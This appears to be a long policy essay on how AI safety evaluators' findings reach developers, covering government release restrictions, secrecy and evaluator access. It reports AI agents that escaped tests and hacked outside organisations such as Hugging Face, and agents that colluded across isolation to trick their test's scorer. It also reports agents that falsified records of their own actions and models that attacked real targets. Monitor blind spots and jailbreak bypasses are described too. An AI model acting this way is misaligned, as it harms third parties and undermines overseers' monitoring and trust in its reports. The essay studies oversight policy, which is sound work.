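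Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to directors and trustees who do not manage launches. Brundage and colleagues go further, recommending that auditors give their full reports to boards and executives even when the public gets a shortened version. This would prevent the loss of detail that seems possible in Astra's case.

The claim that any of this happens in practice rests mostly on inference. Companies publish their decisions and some of their reasons, but rarely say who disagreed. OpenAI's remark about decision-relevant gaps is direct evidence that outside criticism enters the process, but there is no comparable public evidence of a safety team winning a delay with the help of a government finding.

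### Launch dates and short tests

A launch date makes outside findings less likely to change a company's decision. By the time the evaluator reports, the company may have told customers the date and reserved computing power, which makes a delay expensive. A finding that arrives in the last week is also likely to be incomplete, so anyone who wants to launch can truthfully call the evidence preliminary.

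OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could verify the final safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI argued for waiting, or how long a working retest would have taken.

Testing windows can be as short as a few days, as they were for AISI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Apollo Research with GPT-6 Astra. In early August, OpenAI announced that it was still planning to ask governments to test Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. An evaluator who started only after that announcement would have had at most about 18 working days, slightly less than the European Union's benchmark of 20. AISI may have started earlier.

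Some of the pressure comes from OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. It treats expert and third-party evaluations as deeper checks for when the automated results are not enough. Its advisory group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is a sensible aim for a company with products to sell, but it makes the group less likely to recommend a long delay when a finding calls for one.

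OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it announces the change, shows that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit the exception, and OpenAI is not known to have used it. But someone who wants to launch a model could cite a competitor's release as a reason to give a finding less weight.

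Earlier and longer access would help, partly because an evaluator who starts during training can report a problem before the developer sets a launch date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside organisations would be able to evaluate its models during training, before release and afterwards. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that several evaluations could run in parallel and last weeks or months.

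OpenAI began this programme in November with four private organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Critics find the access too narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors have only just started, so nobody can yet say whether they will influence a release.

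### Should developers have to answer findings in writing?

OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require the company to tell an evaluator what it did about a finding. One possible reform is to require the developer to state in writing, before release, whether it has fixed the problem, reduced it, disputed it or decided to accept the risk. The developer would also attach the evidence and name the person responsible. The evaluator would still have no power to stop the launch.

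The best argument for this is that every finding would reach the executives, because somebody senior would have to read it and sign the response. Safety staff would find it easier to insist on a proper discussion, and the evaluator would know what to retest. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to write down that AISI had not verified the final safeguards and explain why it was going ahead. OpenAI did disclose the problem in its system card, but readers of the card could not influence the decision.

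Replying to evaluators' reports need not take much extra work. OpenAI already documents its advisory group's reasoning and, under its newer framework, its justification for accepting a risk. AISI sent OpenAI a little over a dozen reports over about three months in 2025, and writing a page or so in reply to each would not have delayed GPT-5's release.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI contain something similar on a small scale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

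There are reasonable objections. A company's lawyers would worry that a written admission could be used in court after an accident, so they might reduce every answer to a few careful phrases. A file of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. Writing replies leaves engineers less time for repairs, which matters most in the last days before a launch. An evaluator could also delay a release, perhaps unintentionally, by sending a large batch of findings the night before.

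It is harder to predict how requiring signed replies would affect cooperation. Testers and engineers now talk almost daily, and testers can freely mention tentative suspicions. If every such remark required a signed reply, both sides might become more guarded. Developers can also withdraw from voluntary testing, and some might do so to avoid more paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related danger, that auditing becomes a box-ticking exercise.

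Most of these objections apply to a rule that covers every finding. A narrower rule could cover only written reports of serious weaknesses that arrive before an agreed date, and let the developer answer later reports within a few weeks of launch. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks could help define "serious" if the evaluator had a say in the rating. Keeping the answers confidential between the developer, its board and the evaluator would limit the risk of leaks, but the public could not check them.

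Even a narrow rule would not prevent bad decisions, since a chief executive could write "we accept this risk" under every finding and launch on time. But the board could read those answers before the launch, in time to reverse the decision.

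## When a government can delay or restrict a release

AISI and CAISI can only advise a company, but other officials in the same governments may be able to restrict its product or put pressure on it. Once those officials get involved, fixing a weakness can become a condition of release, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to fix it. But a developer may also tell the institutes less if it thinks the information could keep its product off the market. For example, it might leave items off a list of known vulnerabilities like the one Anthropic gave the two institutes in 2025.

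In the summer of 2026, the US government intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The public knows only part of what officials thought was wrong with the models and what they wanted changed.

### The executive order of June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", whom officials help choose. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

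The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, advises on the design of the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about individual models.

Tom's Hardware links the order to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, but no single finding seems to have prompted it. Those discoveries are evidence of a dangerous ability, and the NSA's tests measure the same kind of ability, so a developer may learn from a result that its model is very good at hacking without learning which safeguard to repair. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate",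 and the order does not require developers to change anything in response.

The order also rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, but lawyers still had some concerns. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form", and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny from security officials. Anthropic faced far-reaching scrutiny from those officials ten days after the signing.

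### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

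Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government has not published the letter. Most of what is known about it therefore comes from Anthropic, but a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The technical finding was the bypass that Amazon's researchers had discovered. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says Amazon's report raised fears in the White House about China's access to the model. RANE describes the bypass as a route into Mythos 5, while Anthropic says it affected Fable 5 and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The two products share an underlying model, which probably explains the confusion. It is unclear whether White House officials understood the difference when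 they acted.

At first, nobody told Anthropic what to change. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and by that evening the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It had to work out which report had prompted the order. The order also did not address the jailbreak, which an American customer could have used as easily as a foreign one. A developer that received such a vague finding from an evaluator would probably ask for more information, but Anthropic had to comply at once.

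The exchange became more useful after that. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and trained the new classifier that blocks the technique. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

The government seems to have wanted more than a better filter. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Steptoe lists conditions for the model's return, including that Anthropic look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic presents similar promises as its own commitments, some of which predate the dispute. It has promised to give government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, assign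 technical staff to work with them, and tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It is unclear which of these promises the government demanded.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

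No published account gives a technical finding as the reason for GPT-5.6's staggered release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got hold of the model. Officials approved customers one at a time, using criteria that were not public. AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would have been a good reason for caution, but there is no sign that the White House was acting on that finding.

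CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release belonged entirely to the companies.

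That may be legally correct. But OpenAI had said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach, and when it received the request, a competitor's best models were offline by order of the Commerce Department. Refusing would have taken some courage. Because the government says it never gives permission, it also does not have to explain why it withheld it.

It is not known whether officials told OpenAI to change anything. OpenAI has not attributed any of the fixes it made before launch to the government's review. The delay may have led to fixes that neither side has described, or it may have given intelligence agencies more time with the model without changing it.

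### The unpublished review framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished on time, and the White House arranged a meeting with companies to discuss the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

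OpenAI and Anthropic had at least discussed the AI testing framework with the White House. Developers of open-source models were mostly left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, but then refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

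The best-known model to go through the review is GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted it and called the process "productive". Little else is public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found a weakness in Astra or asked for a fix.

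A columnist at Semafor is less worried. He accepts that nobody would trust a secret procedure for approving medicines, but he thinks the science of AI safety is too immature for the government to be hiding much. He also thinks the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a decent argument for keeping the test questions and some results secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the procedure, since a foreign hacker would gain little from learning how long a review takes or how a company can contest its outcome.

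Another concern is that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, because the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this argument and proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take more time and resources, but many of these centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

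### How much CAISI's tests mattered

Transformer claimed in July that CAISI had played only a minor part in the decisions about both companies' models. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, who then led the centre, on what the model could do. But in Transformer's account, the export controls resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the technical evaluations made little difference.

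This is convincing for the decision to impose the controls, which was triggered by a report from Amazon. If CAISI had given officials a technical case against the model, some of it would probably have appeared in the letter to Anthropic. The request to OpenAI also came from the White House, before the CAISI testing that preceded the public launch.

Most of the evidence against the claim concerns how the restrictions ended. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials soon after the White House first discussed the problem. Tom's Hardware and Anthropic both report that CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before the controls ended. Axios' source said CAISI's testing helped lead to the wider launch of GPT-5.6. If that is right, CAISI had a larger part in the OpenAI case than Transformer suggests, though each account relies heavily on unnamed people.

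Still, a test can come before a decision without influencing it. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Officials who already wanted the models back would have welcomed a favourable report from CAISI, and might have found a way to proceed without one. A case in which CAISI reported that a repair had failed and the government kept the restriction for that reason would be clearer evidence of influence, but no such case is public. CAISI probably had little influence on the decision to restrict these models and somewhat more on when the restrictions ended, if only because officials needed a technical reason to lift them.

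### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has much clearer legal authority. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, so the company would have to act on the finding.

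The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also strengthens the position of outside evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. These exceptions are narrower than those in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

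The Commission first used its new powers to ask questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that companies sometimes do not know what their own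 agents are doing.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. There is also no public sign that the Commission has tested a model itself or told a developer to repair one, so any account of how its powers affect feedback is still mostly prediction.

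### Private auditors and mandatory reviews

Governments can also require testing without doing it themselves. Illinois has done this with an audit law that relies on private auditors. A state that does this does not need to build its own version of AISI, but it does need to ensure that auditors remain independent if the companies they examine pay them. Similarly, a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI oversee the licensing of private auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

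Another bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, goes much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without waiting if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers are helpful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

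### Advice compared with binding conditions

People who favour voluntary testing worry most about delay. In its order, the White House complains of "overly burdensome regulation", and a fixed review of 30 or 60 days would significantly delay companies that release several models a year. But binding powers are not always slow. The Commerce Department took two models off the market three days after their launch, while the European Commission was still gathering information three months after its powers began. The difference is mainly procedural. Officials can act quickly when they do not have to publish their reasons, but they can also more easily act on a misunderstanding.

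Compulsion does not clearly speed up repairs either. Anthropic needed about two weeks for its new classifier while its best product was offline. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day without such pressure, although those flaws were probably easier to correct. Pressure can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problem, since the bypass Anthropic was repairing was probably minor.

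In theory, a company will share its prototypes and known weaknesses more freely with a body that can only advise, because that body cannot use them against it. There is less support for this in the record so far. Anthropic promised the US government more access after the export controls. Companies can also refuse access to a voluntary tester, as Anthropic did when it withheld a later model from AISI. A legal duty to give access would prevent such refusals, but it cannot make a company volunteer a suspicion that nobody has asked about. Companies that hold back in this way leave few public traces, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that it is not happening.

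In 2026, a narrow bypass took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, while OpenAI was able to release GPT-5.6 on 9 July despite the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. Officials had different options because Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not, but the outcomes still seem inconsistent, since the milder finding had the harsher consequence. Anthropic argued that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

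Critics of the government also fear favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners under the order against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. This doesn't prove that officials treated Anthropic more harshly because of the dispute, but published criteria would make that suspicion easier to test.

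Anthropic says it wants such criteria. It has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in such a process, since a common rule would also bind its competitors. But it also identifies the main weakness of informal pressure, which is that nobody is accountable for it. Under a purely advisory system, the developer is at least clearly responsible for what it releases. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI limited its launch because the government asked it to, the White House said the decision was OpenAI's, and CAISI could not publish its assessment. A statute could require the government to give written reasons and allow a company to appeal.

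Companies can also delay models on their own. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. The six-week delay was longer than the review period in the executive order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress could empower CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, to determine when a pause is warranted, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

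That would put testing and the power to stop a model in the same small office, and companies might then be warier of its testers. The British parliamentary committee's proposal, under which AISI would supply evidence and a separate regulator would decide, seems better designed to protect candid conversations. The separation would be incomplete, because the regulator would presumably read what AISI sent it. A law could reduce the problem further by giving companies a set period to fix weaknesses they report themselves before the regulator may penalise them. Officials would still need an exception for the most dangerous findings, which companies would also be most tempted to hide.

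## Secrecy, dependence and interrupted access

Government evaluators also keep most of their findings confidential. They have a good reason while a weakness remains open, because anyone with an account could use a published jailbreak the same day. There is usually less reason for secrecy once the developer has fixed the weakness and a retest has confirmed the fix. But a competitor's product may have the same weakness, or the developer may have blocked one attack without fixing the class of weakness behind it, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.6. In those cases the evaluator would have to wait longer or describe the problem only in general terms.

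If an evaluator's findings are never published, other developers lose the chance to check their own products for the same faults, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a British government annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. There seems to be no public record of how serious these were or how many the developers fixed.

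### The halt to CAISI's reports

The case for secrecy is much weaker for measurements of capability. A criminal who reads in a report that a model can break into a simulated network still has to get past the model's safeguards, and the report does not help with that. Officials stopped CAISI's public assessments even though they mostly covered what models could do and how they compared with each other.

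In June 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented that month's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the account, saying that many agencies contribute to the president's AI policy and work closely together. CAISI kept testing models for the government. Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing, and thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House had also told CAISI to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

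Officials finished the order's review framework in August but have not published it. That month, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, so either the order is taking a long time to implement or a temporary halt has become policy. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles and share the data with the public.

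### Who controls the wording

As long as the American centre publishes nothing, the public learns of its findings mainly from system cards, which developers write. It is unclear whether either institute can insist on a correction before a card comes out. Cards sometimes include unresolved findings, and OpenAI deserves credit for including them in its cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. But readers cannot see what a card omits, and a few sentences about an outside test leave little room to explain how the test worked.

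AISI's own publications let readers check what developers report about its tests. Its later account of the Astra test gave a much higher rate of attacks than OpenAI's card had, and nobody outside would have known the figures differed if AISI had not published its account.

AISI gave a fuller report on 1 December 2026, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 a run, so the five-hour run was probably one of the quickest. AISI also explained why the test was easier than a real attack. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one Windows security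 feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. The result, its limits and the company's reply became public about two weeks after the model's release, too late to affect any public argument about whether to release it but early enough to help people who defend networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while cautioning that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A confidential report to OpenAI would not have reached the people who need that advice.

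### Does the need for access soften reports?

AISI has to ask the same few companies for access to every new model, and a harsh report might make the next request harder. This could lead testers to soften their reports even if no company threatened them. A tester who wanted to stay on good terms would be more likely to choose a milder word or move a bad result further down the page than to change a number, so the softening would be hard to detect.

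The most direct evidence comes from METR, a private evaluator that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators explain that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redaction. They also made some changes to emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

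METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. The pressure METR describes came from wanting developers to keep giving evaluators access, and AISI has much the same reason to want good relations with them. AISI's staff probably think about this at least sometimes when they write reports.

However, at least one developer does not seem to have withdrawn AISI's access after an unwelcome report. AISI published an account of Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organisations in August, and in September it reported that Astra often attacked outside targets, although OpenAI was presenting the model as better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence is incomplete because outsiders see only what AISI chose to publish. A parliamentary committee that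 could read the confidential reports alongside the public ones could judge better.

AISI may also feel pressure in the opposite direction. It gave the Zero Energy results to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he gave a speech on 30 November saying that AI had reached a "tipping point". Burnham wants AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. If ministers want AI to seem urgent, AISI has little reason to play down an alarming result. AISI described its figures as "a floor, not a ceiling", but its long list of caveats suggests that it was not trying to exaggerate.

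### CAISI and the White House

The American centre depends on developers for access and on the White House for its survival. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the parent agency, has since also been the centre's acting director.

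The centre's new name follows President Trump's decision in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's AI work. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its job is to keep America in the lead.

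In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at CAISI, as the centre was by then called, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money because its budget is still $10 million.

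Both could turn out to be right, because the centre might gain influence over decisions and lose the freedom to contradict them. The White House is not known to have changed any of the centre's findings, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it had, because the centre no longer publishes reports that they could compare with the government's statements. The informality of the arrangement makes this worse, since no public document sets out what the White House may ask for or whether it can see a report before the developer does.

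In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the sophistication of the centre's testing. This praise is some evidence that the testing is good, because OpenAI undergoes it and its engineers know whether the reports are any good. But it is little evidence that the centre is independent, since a company would also like an evaluator that is competent, discreet and unable to delay its products.

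### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic did not give AISI pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* adds that Anthropic promised in its announcement to work with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

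AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the exclusion in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic told AISI who could have the model but not why.

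A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

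This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is most dangerous to those who have not fixed theirs, and a government will want to start with its own networks. The argument is weaker for a model that the company is about to sell to the public anyway. The official's description of a standing policy is also a little hard to reconcile with recent practice, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. Perhaps the US reviewed Astra first, and AISI got the model afterwards.

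Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond. The companies had to choose between excluding AISI and angering the White House, and Anthropic had learned from the export controls in June how damaging that anger could be. In his letter, de Zoete said that AISI still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models.

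Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's access to the models returned after 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. AISI may have been without the models for longer, and its exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and it is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

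A seventeen-day gap is still long for an evaluator, since some pre-release tests have lasted less than a week. A gap in access can also prevent a retest. Mythos 5 committed most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident. Anthropic later said that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely to behave that way in a simulation, but AISI could not check this because it did not have the new model. AISI's own pause on Mythos testing might have prevented a full retest at the time anyway.

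Narayan warned that a country which depends on foreign technology should not assume that any such arrangement is permanent, though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. A British law could make pre-release access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That might work for an ordinary commercial product, but it would not get AISI access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to Americans. The US centre could share its results under the two institutes' agreement, but that would depend on the administration that had asked for the delay.

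Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. Other institutes and private evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and AISI could help set requirements for British auditing firms. It could also do more research on how to verify what AI systems are doing and trace agents' actions. This work would probably keep AISI useful during a dispute with Washington, but it would not identify problems in unreleased models.

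### Private evaluators inside the companies

Embedded assessments could help with some of these problems, because evaluators already working inside a company do not have to negotiate access again for each model. So far the evaluators have come from private research organisations, which have no government authority. The first two assessments, both in 2026, were small.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents. According to GovAI, the work uncovered several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One let mislabeled activity escape the monitors. Another was a bug that left some agents unmonitored when they worked on behalf of other agents, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR thought some weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is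 a good argument for working on site. But this was a one-off exercise with only a tentative plan for a follow-up, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

The assessment at OpenAI began in late July as a two-day visit by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. The team raised questions about the data and noted gaps in successive drafts, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all. METR reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI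 says the assessment informed its own analysis of the incident.

METR could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. It had so many long transcripts that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. METR could therefore describe what the agents in the incident had done, but could not say whether OpenAI's changes would prevent a repeat, which a retest in a feedback loop is supposed to establish.

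Before publication, OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The team states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it comes from investigators who admit that concern for future cooperation affected how they handled redactions.

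### Rules for publication, replies and escalation

GovAI wants future assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. It considers less demanding options, such as announcing only that an assessment took place, but warns that this could give people a false sense of security. The developer could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would decide the final text and would state whether any redactions affected its conclusions.

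GovAI also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, leaving the evaluator free to disclose only the purpose and dates of its visit. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the worst reports, which the public most needs. The clause therefore seems unwise, except perhaps for a first trial.

Developers would have to respond publicly, saying which recommendations they accepted, setting out a timetable, explaining why they rejected any others and reporting on progress. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These rules would have helped with both of the 2026 assessments. METR would have known whom to approach at Anthropic about a refusal, and OpenAI would have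 had to explain its repairs publicly.

Working inside a company may make an evaluator more dependent on it. People who share an office for months become friends, and some will hope for a job there. GovAI suggests that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between assignments and wait before joining a company they have assessed. Rotation is difficult because few people have the necessary skills and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. These rules would not secure access either. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit what private evaluators see or do without them altogether.

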